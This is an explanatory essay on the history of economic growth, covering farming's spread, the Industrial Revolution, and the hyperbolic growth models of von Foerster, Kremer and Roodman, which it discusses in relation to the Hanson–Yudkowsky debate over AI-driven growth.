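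Zahid and colleagues concluded that global climate or human biology set the long-run growth rate, rather than how people got their food. Projecting growth of 0.04% a year back from the billion people alive in 1800 gave them only a few individuals around 50,000 years ago, which they considered consistent with a small African population that had grown at this rate since before then. But modern humans had already existed for about 150,000 years by then, so earlier growth must have been slower. Genetic studies that Zahid and colleagues cite also date the start of the human expansion to before farming. On this reading, growth did accelerate, but Hanson was wrong to attribute the acceleration to farming.

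The evidence does not quite rule out the faster growth that Hanson's model attributes to farming. The Wyoming and Colorado measurement ends 6,000 years ago, only about 800 years after farming overtook foraging in his model, so it mostly covers a time when he also expected farming to have little effect on world growth. The review *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* likewise describes farming's explosive potential as hard to detect before the middle of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. An estimate for all of North America runs until 800 years ago and shows no lasting jump when farming arrived, but it puts growth at 0.05%, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, a range that includes Hanson's farming rate.

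Zahid and colleagues also compared their result with world population estimates that do not use radiocarbon, which also gave about 0.04%. This check is weaker than it seems because researchers have usually assumed the prehistoric part of such global series instead of inferring it from data, as Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) point out in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* The 1978 estimates behind Hanson's curve may have the same weakness. A commenter on *does economic history point toward a singularity* thought "the data are so bad" that elaborate statistics may add little to verbal argument.

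### Booms and crashes behind a flat average

Both 0.0003% and 0.04% are far below the growth rates anthropologists have observed among living foragers, which are typically more than 1% a year. At 1%, a group of 100 people would grow to 7.5 billion in less than two thousand years. Anthropologists call this contradiction the forager population paradox.

Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, calculated what would hold ten small-scale societies, including five forager groups, at zero growth. For a society with the average birth and death rates of the ten, life expectancy at birth would have to fall from about 35 years to 21, or births per woman from 6.0 to 3.8. Catastrophes alone could offset growth in the slower-growing societies. But in the fastest-growing ones, a catastrophe that multiplied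 child deaths by five and adult deaths by twenty would have to strike more than once a decade. Gurven and Davison therefore favour a combination of occasional catastrophes and somewhat higher mortality or lower fertility than today's foragers have.

Historical records show this kind of instability. Tallavaara and Jørgensen used tax lists to track the population of the Sámi, who lived by hunting and gathering in northern Norway and Finland in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. It grew by 1% to 3% a year in good periods and then crashed. War caused one collapse in Finland between 1577 and 1590. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth and coincided with complaints of hunger and scarce game.

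Radiocarbon curves cannot show swings like these. Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested this by simulating a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drawing 5,000 artificial dates from it and building the usual summed curve, which showed only the average. They argue that a forager population's long-run growth rate measures how fast the land's capacity to feed people was rising, and that we can learn little from it about births and deaths.

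This supports Hanson's use of population as a stand-in for output, which assumes a slowly rising ceiling of this kind. But it changes what a growth mode means. Foragers could multiply as fast as many farmers when they had food and space. Farming raised the number of people an area could support, and the skeletal evidence suggests that each population reached the new limit within centuries. If so, the smooth 909-year doubling time is largely an average over many local booms that started at different times.

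### Who got ahead

Europe offers the best evidence on who gained, because researchers have DNA from many people who lived there before, during and after the change. Farmers began spreading out of the Middle East about 11,000 years ago, and those who entered Europe came from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. In *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) sequenced 317 ancient genomes and analysed them with published data, covering more than 1,600 people in all. They found a genetic boundary running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. Farmers almost completely replaced foragers in many areas west of it, while ancestry hardly changed to the east in the same period.

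The outcome also varied within the west. In Britain, farmers from the continent seem to have replaced the foragers completely, and forager ancestry never recovered. In Iberia, farmers arrived abruptly along the coasts and then gradually mixed with the locals. Across Neolithic Europe, mixed populations had about 80% farmer and 20% forager ancestry, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, and the forager share rose as farming communities absorbed their neighbours. Individual shares varied widely. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports local forager ancestry of 9% to 20% in individuals from Romania and 9% to 97% in individuals from Poland. Some Polish foragers had no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 B.C., according to *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland*.

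In the Baltic region, farming arrived gradually, with little or no ancestry from incoming farmers, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*. Allentoft and colleagues date the first domesticated plants and animals there to only about 4,800 years ago. Hanson's claim that farmers gained only small leads because their methods spread to others fits the Baltic much better than Britain.

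Where farmers did take over, their main advantage was numbers. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread of farmers along the Danube and the Rhine and compared the results with 67 ancient genomes. In the best fit, local farming populations were about five times as large as forager ones (plausible range three to seven). The two groups competed little and mixed more over time, for perhaps 70 generations, though that figure is very uncertain.

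*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas et al., 2025) fits a model of competition between foragers and incoming farmers to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, eastern Iberia and the Japanese island of Kyushu. In all three, farmers started at about one seventh of the foragers' numbers. When the model started with one farmer for every ten foragers, farmers usually became the majority within 400 years, while foragers rarely disappeared in less than 300 years. The model cannot show how foragers disappeared, because its "mortality" term combines violence, disease, lost hunting grounds and emigration. For the three real cases, the analysis also included only outcomes in which farmers survived.

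The farmers' lead did not last either. About 5,000 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea began spreading west, and within a thousand years their descendants had replaced or mixed with the existing population across most of Europe.

### One change of mode or several

Farming began independently in several parts of the world. Most counts include at least six centres (south-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mesoamerica, the Andes and eastern North America), and some include ten or more, depending on how strictly archaeologists define independence. None of these peoples could have taken the whole world's gains from farming, because oceans, deserts and distance kept most of them apart. "The world economy" is also a loose term for this period, since world product in 5000 B.C. is a sum over regions that mostly did not trade with one another.

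Many peoples took up farming within a few thousand years of each other, after at least two hundred thousand years in which nobody had. This suggests a shared cause, such as the warmer and steadier climate. In this sense there was one worldwide change, and it was sudden on a scale of two million years. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* dates the lasting shifts to settled life, farming and states to between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. By its estimate, ten thousand years is 3% of our species' existence but about 500 human generations.

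Few of those generations would have noticed the shift. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* describes crop domestication as usually taking millennia, as did the move from wild food to dependence on crops. Farmers reached the southern edge of Scandinavia around 5200 B.C. and stopped there for more than a thousand years. After 4000 B.C., migrants carried farming rapidly as far as central Sweden. The foragers already living there experienced a fast change whose gains went to others.

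## The Industrial Revolution

Economic historians can measure the rise of industry far better than the rise of farming, because landlords, churches and tax collectors left written accounts. For England they have reconstructed total output for nearly every year since 1270. World estimates are rougher, but good enough to show that growth sped up.

Hanson's two fitted curves give different forecasts, but they nearly coincide between 1500 and 1900, so they are a useful summary of the underlying estimates. His published parameters imply the following growth rates.

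| Year | World growth, sum of four exponentials | World growth, CES model | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming era | 0.08% | 0.08% | 900 years |
| 1500 | 0.16% | 0.13% | 500 years |
| 1700 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 140 years |
| 1800 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 70 years |
| 1900 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 27 years |
| 1950 | 4.1% | 3.7% | 18 years |

A smooth curve spreads a sudden change over the decades around it, so the growth rates for 1500 and 1700 are probably too high. After 1950 the economy's doubling time settled near 15 years, the figure in Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article. By then growth had sped up roughly sixtyfold over a few centuries.

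The speed-up also raised living standards, which earlier growth had hardly done. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) find in *GDP per capita since 1820* that world output per head rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010. Population rose from about one billion to seven billion, so total output grew around seventyfold, or one doubling every 31 years. At the farming-era rate, total output would have grown by 16% over the same period.

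### A step around 1800 or a long build-up

In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. If Britain grew more slowly after 1760 than people had thought, it must have been richer beforehand, and some of its growth must have come earlier, whereas the traditional story has growth beginning around 1800 with factories and steam engines.

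Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives reconstructed growth rates for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards.

| Period | Total output, % a year | Population, % a year | Output per head, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s to 1400s | −0.30 | −1.06 | 0.76 |
| 1600s to 1650s | 0.41 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| 1650s to 1700 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| 1700 to 1750s | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
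| 1750s to 1800s | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 1800s to 1850s | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.74 |

Total output accelerated markedly, with the doubling time falling from about 140 years to 58 and then to 34. Output per head shows no such acceleration, growing no faster in the early nineteenth century than after the Black Death or in the late seventeenth century. In those earlier episodes, however, population was falling, so each survivor had more land and tools, and a country cannot keep growing richer that way. After 1750, for the first time, output per head rose while population grew quickly.

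Broadberry also stresses that Britain's economy stopped shrinking. Italy and Spain also had periods of growth, but they lost much of what they gained, while Britain tended to hold each new level until the next rise. Much of the move out of farming came before the factories. Farming employed 58% of English workers in 1522 and 37% of British workers in 1759.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, approach the question through productivity, meaning how much a given amount of land, labour and capital can produce. They infer it from wages and population. England's land is fixed, so extra workers have to farm poorer soil or crowd onto the same fields, and wages fall. In their simplest model the wage is

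W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is land, L is labour, and α measures how steeply wages fall as workers multiply. The Black Death let them estimate α, because it cut the number of workers for reasons that had nothing to do with the economy. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives α = 0.70, so 1% more workers lowers wages by about 0.7%.

With α known, any change in wages not due to population must come from productivity. Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and wages rose. Then population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher. During the seventeenth century, England began to support more people at better wages than the old relationship allowed.

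In the version of their paper published in 2025, Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Earlier drafts also dated the start of growth to 1600 but estimated different rates. The first draft, which Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) summarised, had growth of 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. A 2023 draft had 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The starting date is also uncertain. In the simplest model, there is a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

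The estimated size of the later step in productivity growth depends on how one treats land. Before steam, most energy came from horses, human muscle and firewood, which needed land to grow fodder, food and trees, whereas coal did not. If Bouscasse and colleagues assume that land stayed as important as before, productivity growth jumps to 16% a decade after 1810. If they let its importance fall, as rents suggest it did, productivity growth is 5% a decade, and the escape from dependence on land explains much of the rest. They accept that this escape could also count as productivity growth. For Hanson's purposes the distinction matters little, because a growth mode is about output, and getting around a bottleneck is what a new way of producing would do.

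The strongest evidence for a late, sudden start to growth came from the economic historian Gregory Clark's series, which shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark himself remarked that the swings in the series would be inexplicable if real. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the difference between their estimates and Clark's to an error in his 2010 series, which created a false drop of about a fifth in the 1540s. Broadberry objects that Clark assumed people always worked the same number of days a year, though other evidence suggests that the number rose over a long period after the Black Death.

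Broadberry's accounts, which start from output rather than wages, show productivity falling between the 1450s and the 1640s and then growing by 0.3% to 0.5% a year until the 1860s, with no jump around 1800. The output-based and wage-based methods therefore both put the start of sustained productivity growth in the seventeenth century, although they use the same population estimates after about 1540. The later acceleration in total output came mostly from more people, more capital and freedom from the limits of land.

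The amount of warning a similar transition would give depends on which earlier growth rate is used for comparison. British output growth quadrupled in about a century, between the early 1700s and the early 1800s. A century is a ninth of the farming era's 900-year doubling time, which is equivalent to less than two years in an economy that doubles every 15 years. It is seven tenths of Britain's own 140-year doubling time just beforehand, which is equivalent to about ten years. Hanson's estimate of three years from the first visible sign to annual doubling is close to the short end of this range, and it assumes a much larger speed-up.

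### Why the new economy looked small

A sector's contribution to total growth is its growth rate multiplied by its share of output. A sector with 1% of output that grows by 10% a year adds a tenth of a percentage point, less than the difference between a good harvest and a poor one. If the rest of the economy grows at 1% and both rates stay fixed, the sector's share of output rises and total growth approaches 10%.

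| Years | New sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 23% | 3.1% |
| 60 | 63% | 6.7% |
| 80 | 90% | 9.1% |

Someone who watched only the total would see almost no change for twenty years and then a sharp acceleration, even though the new sector grew at the same pace throughout.

English coal followed this pattern. In figures that Bouscasse and colleagues take from the historian E. A. Wrigley, coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92% in 1850. Coal use doubled about every 37 years over those three centuries, while energy from all other sources took more than 200 years to double. Coal's growth rose after 1750 from about 1% a year to between 2% and 3%, so its rate was not fixed, but most of the acceleration in total energy use came from coal's rising share. Broadberry, following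 the economic historian Robert Allen, traces the industry's rise to the growth of London, which made firewood expensive enough for coal shipped from Newcastle to compete.

Scientific journals, which Hanson identified as a possible early form of the industrial mode, fit the same pattern. Their number doubled about every 30 years from 1650 until around 1750, when it began doubling every 15 years. World product reached that industrial pace two centuries later.

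It would have been hard to recognise at the time. As Hanson notes, an economy often contains processes that grow much faster than the whole, and nearly all of them slow down as the economy's size limits them. Hanson chose journals with hindsight, but a forecaster in 1750 would have had to know that journals mattered and that, say, a fashionable luxury trade did not.

People who judged the Industrial Revolution by its share of the economy would also have underrated it. When machines make something more cheaply, its price falls, so the sector's share of spending can shrink while its output soars. British industry produced about 41% of national output by value in 1700 and only 33% in 1801, according to Broadberry, although industrial output had grown faster than the whole economy since 1759. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing.

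### How far ahead Britain got

By Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output peaked at around 9% in the late nineteenth century. The United States produced 27% of world output just after the Second World War, according to The Wire's *Who Was Most Dominant in World Trade*.

Britain's lead was much greater in manufacturing. A textbook table in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives Britain 1.9% of world manufacturing in 1750, 19.9% in 1860 and a peak of 22.9% in 1880. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* gives a higher figure of 31.8% in 1870, but it leaves at most 11% for all of Asia, while the Macmillan table gives China and South Asia alone 28% in 1860. On either estimate, Britain made between a fifth and a third of the world's manufactured goods with about one fortieth of its people, though the rest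 of the world combined always made more.

In 1870, Britain's output per head was the highest in Europe and above that of the United States, and only Australia's was higher, according to the IEA (2016), a London think tank. Between 1730 and 1800, however, real wages had fallen slightly while productivity rose. Friedrich Engels blamed employers for keeping the gains, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall to population growth, which pushed wages down as fast as productivity pushed them up.

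The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's manufacturing output per head. His figures, reprinted by Macmillan, show how long other countries took to catch up with Britain. Britain's lead over each country is Britain's figure divided by that country's.

| Britain's manufacturing per head as a multiple of | 1750 | 1830 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
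| Germany | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| France | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| China | 1.3 | 4 | 16 | 38 |
| India | 1.4 | 4 | 21 | 58 |

The figures for China and India are so small that rounding makes their multiples very rough. The United States reached Britain's 1860 level in the late 1890s, and Belgium and Germany reached it a few years later, so Britain led them by about 40 years. In 1913, France was still slightly below that level, and Russia was below even Britain's 1830 level.

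Rivals were slow to copy British machines partly because doing so was unprofitable at first. Allen argues that British inventors designed machines that burned coal to save labour because coal was cheap and labour expensive in Britain. In a country with low wages and expensive coal, the same machine could lose money. Later engineers improved the machines until they were worth using almost anywhere. Because this delay did not depend on secrecy, rivals could not have ended it by stealing designs.

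Catching up was also easier in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy. By Broadberry's figures, German industry had matched British output per worker by 1891, but the German economy as a whole passed Britain's only between 1950 and 1973, because Germany kept many more people on low-productivity farms and lagged in services. American industry was already about 50% more productive per worker than British industry around 1870. Britain still led the United States overall at that date because only 22% of its workers were in farming, compared with half of American workers.

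### Copying, conquest and the rest of the world

Hanson's forecast of moderate inequality in the next transition rests partly on this history. In his Overcoming Bias post *Outside View of Singularity*, he wrote that Western Europe seemed to go through the Industrial Revolution as a unit, so Britain "did not gain much" on its neighbours, while Western Europe gained more on outsiders. He attributed this to groups finding it harder to displace one another when they share information and trade.

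Bairoch's figures support Hanson's claim about Britain's neighbours if one compares 1750 with 1913, but not for two generations in between. In 1860, Britain manufactured four times as much per head as Germany and three times as much as France. Its lead grew no larger partly because British output doubled only every 34 years, so a 40-year start gave it little more than one doubling. The same delay would matter far more if growth were faster, which was central to the 2008 dispute.

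For outsiders, the inequality was large. Between 1820 and 1913, Western Europe's share of world output rose from 23.6% to 33.5%, and that of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rose from 1.9% to 21.7%, according to Maddison's figures as reported by the technology news site Silicon Canals. The share of Asia without Japan fell from 56.2% to 21.9%. Population growth in North America explains part of this shift, and a region's output can rise while its share falls. But Bairoch estimates that manufacturing output per person in China and India also fell, by more than half.

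Britain extended its power partly by force. The East India Company, a trading company founded in 1600, ruled most of India by the 1820s, and Britain compelled China to open its ports in the Opium Wars. By 1913 Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output, but its empire governed nearly a quarter of the world's people. Shares of world output therefore badly understate how much power an early lead can bring.

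Conquest and trade are hard to separate here. In Overcoming Bias' *Britain Was Too Small*, Hanson quotes a historian's estimate that without foreign markets British incomes per person would have risen by 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%. The same historian credits British military power with opening many of those markets. The estimate supports Hanson's argument, because it implies that the leader could not have grown rich by itself. But the leader's dependence may not protect the weaker party, since Britain dominated the Indian and Chinese customers it depended on.

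A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that no blacksmith used industry to take over the world, though the continent of Europe more or less did. Whether the case favours Hanson or Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether an AI project resembles a blacksmith, a country or a continent. The evidence on firms favours Hanson. According to Broadberry, Britain's leading industries in the late nineteenth century consisted of many small firms clustered in the same districts and open to foreign competition, and no single company controlled the new methods. Britain as a country, however, led the rest for decades before the United States overtook it. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a single organisation to do what took thousands of British firms, their foreign customers and a navy, and no organisation has yet done so.

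## The rival model: continuous, hyperbolic acceleration

Hanson divided the past into eras, each with its own growth rate, and treated the arrival of farming and of industry as breaks between them. Other researchers see no breaks in the same record. They argue that larger populations and economies produce more ideas and therefore grow faster, and that this has been happening for at least ten thousand years. On this view, farming and industry were periods when growth ran somewhat ahead of a single trend. If the trend continues, output becomes infinite on a calculable date.

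### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known date comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. They calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. According to *Time*, von Foerster did not really believe this would happen.

They started from ordinary exponential growth, in which births minus deaths are a fixed fraction of the population. Roodman points out what this assumes. If two towns each grow by 1% a year, together they also grow by 1%, whether or not their inhabitants ever meet. Real people compete for land and copy each other's inventions. If copying outweighs competition, a bigger population grows faster, and the equation becomes

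dN/dt = a · N^(1+k)

where N is population and k measures how strongly growth rises with size. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population from the start of the Christian era to 1958, and the best value of k was about 1.

When k is 1, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before doomsday. In 1968, with 59 years to go, the formula required growth of 1.7% a year. Real growth peaked that year at 2.1%, so the population was running ahead of the formula. Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that it was still ahead, and Willms notes that this remained true in 1994. But by 2000 the formula required 3.7%, and real growth had been falling for three decades. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* says population dropped off the curve around that year. It adds that a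 doomsday around 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also fits the data reasonably well, so the famous date was less precise than it looked.

### How a larger population could grow faster

The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in a 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He built on the idea that more people means more inventors, whose discoveries everybody can use. Any number of farmers can use the same way of ploughing at once, but they can't all use the same field.

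The wage formula from the English case, W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α, helps explain how this produces hyperbolic growth. Before industry, wages stayed near subsistence because population rose whenever there was spare food. If the wage W and the amount of land Z are constant, productivity A must rise in proportion to L^α, so the population L grows at 1/α times the rate of productivity. If each person also has the same small chance of thinking of an improvement, the growth rate of productivity is proportional to population. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population too, as von Foerster and his colleagues found.

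Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and compared each period's growth with the population at its start. Roodman reports that, for the data up to 1960, Kremer estimated that growth rises with population to the power 1.22 (standard error 0.11). These data end just before fertility began to fall around the world.

In 2019 the idea spread among AI forecasters when the blogger Scott Alexander retold von Foerster's story in an essay also released on the SSC Podcast (2019). Alexander credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later defended the hyperbolic reading in public.

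### Growth rate as a power of size

David Roodman, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, applied the model to world product instead of population because he thought output a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. Without randomness, his equation is

growth rate of y = s · y^B

where y is world product, s is a constant and B measures how much growth depends on size. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles. With B at 0.55, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 46%. Any value above 0 leads to infinity in a finite time, and a lower value only postpones it.

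The time left is easy to work out. If the economy is growing at rate g, then g itself rises by B · g² a year. Its reciprocal 1/g therefore falls by B every year and reaches zero after

1 / (B · g) years.

With B at 0.55 and growth at 3%, that is 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. An economy on this path would develop as follows.

| Years from now | Growth rate | Time until the next doubling | Output compared with today |
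|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 19 years | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 13 years | 2 times |
| 40 | 9% | 6.5 years | 7 times |
| 50 | 17% | 3.4 years | 24 times |
| 60 | 300% | 10 weeks | over 4,000 times |

Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. For the first twenty years the economy would look much like today's but grow a little faster.

Roodman's full model adds a constant rate of loss and a random shock at every moment. Kremer had fitted a smooth relationship and treated the remaining differences as separate errors. In Roodman's version a shock alters everything that follows, as it does in the models that traders use to price options. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly. The model can therefore generate alternative histories, and Open Philanthropy shows twenty that start from 10,000 B.C., when Roodman puts world product at $1.6 billion (four million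 people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars). Growth explodes by 3000 B.C. in one of them and still has not exploded by A.D. 5000 in others.

### What the fit gives

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, based on data from 10,000 B.C. to 2019. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Under the model, starting from world product in 2019, the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible.

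He also fitted the model to other versions of the data.

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World product from 10,000 B.C. to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with ancient figures cut by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with ancient figures raised up to 2.7-fold | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million B.C., yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
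| World population only | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Large errors in the ancient figures barely change the projected date of infinite output, but recent data change it substantially. Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the date sixteen years later. Hanson's own hyperbolic fit, which missed the data by 10% on average, had put it in 2004.

The 2047 date is also forty years earlier than the one the simple formula gives from today's growth rate, which is 61 years from 2026, or 2087. The dates differ because Roodman's curve passes close to the actual size of the economy in 2019 but does not match its actual growth rate. With B at 0.55, a curve that reaches infinity 28 years later must already be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the recorded rate. By 2025 it must be growing by more than 8%, while recorded growth was 3.5%. The curve rises 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, a period in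 which real output doubled. Hanson's two curves overshot by about as much, but he fitted them in 2000, before the years they overshot, while Roodman's data already included those years.

When Roodman included data back to one million B.C., the model gave early humans a 98% chance of never taking off. He suggests that human history may have been a lucky accident, which only the survivors are around to study, or that the model may be too simple to cover both a million years of near-standstill and a few thousand years of rapid growth. He prefers to start at 10,000 B.C., partly because by then language had changed how ideas spread.

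Roodman also checked whether the Industrial Revolution was an ordinary fluctuation. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of them, a two-sided p-value of about 0.1. That is weak evidence on its own, but output in 1870 and 1913 also came out above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier surprises to the data. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row at any given point would be one in a thousand. Such a run could start at about a dozen points in the series, so the chance of seeing one somewhere is closer to one in a hundred. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is the claim that Hanson's model starts from.

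### Garfinkel's review

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the first farmers until the twentieth century. He found almost no evidence that it did so before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

His most damaging finding is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 B.C. to 400 B.C. ultimately rest on a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer and Roodman took their population figures for this period from the 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who admitted to pulling numbers out of the sky, though "not often." Hanson's farming-era figures have the same origin, so none of the three models provides an independent check on the others.

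When Garfinkel fitted a growth equation like Roodman's to the population estimates up to 1700, the exponent fell between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, the value for plain exponential growth. He concluded that a single step up around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as continuous acceleration. He also doubted the mechanism, because much growth before industry came from clearing land and spreading crops, and he was sceptical that population explains why institutions and culture changed.

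In a later addendum he gave further reasons for preferring a step change. Prominent economic historians mostly describe the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth worked, though they disagree about the cause. It also happened in a small part of the world. If more people meant more inventions, it should have been likelier to happen in China, which had something like thirty times Britain's population. Modern countries also grow at different rates for reasons that have little to do with size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, which suggests that removing an obstacle can make growth jump.

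Roodman's model has one number for the whole world and assumes that every idea spreads everywhere at once, so it cannot represent one country gaining a lead over others. Britain kept a forty-year lead over Germany in manufacturing, which would have been impossible if ideas had spread that quickly.

### Parameters, priors and errors

In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano concedes the problem with the ancient data, and his arithmetic shows that the evidence for acceleration before industry depends largely on how many people were alive in A.D. 1. If the economy grew fivefold between A.D. 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold. The standard estimates imply an increase of roughly fiftyfold, so growth must have accelerated within the farming era. But if the estimate for A.D. 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled between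 then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is close enough to fiftyfold that no acceleration is needed.

Christiano argued that without that evidence the choice rests on other grounds, which he thought favoured continuous acceleration. Three exponentials need six adjustable numbers (a size and a doubling time for each), while Roodman's model needs four. A model with more adjustable numbers will fit better even when it is wrong. Any particular version of it also starts out less probable, because confidence must be spread over every combination of those numbers. Christiano also wrote that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 "terribly", and those are the best data available.

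Hanson had run into the same trouble, since he needed an unnamed fourth term or a very gradual CES combination to fit the speed-up. Garfinkel replied that people can believe in an industrial transition without believing that growth followed a sum of exponentials during it. The transition could have been a messy shift lasting a few centuries. He also thought that the figures after 1500 were too rough to settle the matter. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Part of the early growth also came from a one-off event, the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in Europe and Asia.

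Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about how much to trust simplicity. Garfinkel wrote that a hyperbola is often the simplest curve through anything that has recently sped up, but he was suspicious of extending it because the speed-up more often comes from a change of phase. He listed seven ways in which industrial economies differ from farming ones, including their energy sources, schooling, laws and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list counts against a sudden change unless something made all seven happen together. If they arrived separately, growth would accelerate smoothly. Garfinkel thought the changes had come within the same few centuries and had partly caused one another, though he found the usual accounts of how this happened unsatisfying.

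Roodman, commenting on the same post, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 leads to infinity and his own estimate was about 0.5. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also objected that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had said what kind of errors their models allow. If a researcher claims only that output equals some curve plus an error, every curve fits, because the error absorbs whatever is left over. A real test requires independent errors. An S-curve that flattens in 1950 while population keeps climbing will miss in the same direction every decade after that, which shows that the model is wrong.

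His other objection was that Hanson gives a formula for output at each date but no rule for how an economy's present state determines what it does next. This is fair, because Hanson's curves describe when growth changed but not why. But Roodman's own statistical test has a gap too, since it rejects constant exponential growth over the whole of history, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel believes in. Nobody in the exchange had fitted a series of growth modes with an explicit model of random shocks and compared it with Roodman's model. Christiano expected Roodman's model to do better in such a comparison on the Chinese population series, but he did not report running it.

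Roodman also argued that Hanson's view, like his own, implies infinite growth in finite time. If each mode lasts ten doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before, a 150-year industrial era would be followed by a mode lasting eighteen months, then one lasting about five days. These durations add up to a finite total, as the doubling times in hyperbolic growth do. The argument holds only if new modes keep coming, which Hanson doubted.

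### The slowdown since the 1960s

Neither model fits the past sixty years well. Since 1960, output has landed lower and lower in the range that Roodman's model predicts. Christiano considered the modern slowdown one of the two main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, along with the slow growth recorded in the centuries before 1500. Hanson's curves also overshoot recent growth.

Most of the slowdown comes from slower population growth. Growth in world product is roughly population growth plus growth in output per head. Population growth fell from 2.1% in 1968 to about half that by 2020. Growth in world product fell by about the same amount, from about 4.7% a year in the decades after 1950 to 3.5% in 2025. Growth in output per head has been much steadier, averaging 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820.

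Families had fewer children as they became richer. Women worldwide averaged 4.97 births each in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Falling fertility breaks the feedback loop in Kremer's model, where extra output always led to more people.

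Output can still pay for machines, schools and research, and Roodman examined whether that is enough to make growth explosive. In his illustrative economy, capital, people and education each have a weight of 0.3 in production, and natural resources have a weight of 0.1. Another parameter, φ, measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 0, a dollar of research always adds the same amount to technology. If φ is −3, each doubling of technology divides that amount by eight. American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest a φ of about −3, so ideas have become much harder to find. Even so, Roodman's economy remains explosive for any φ above −9.

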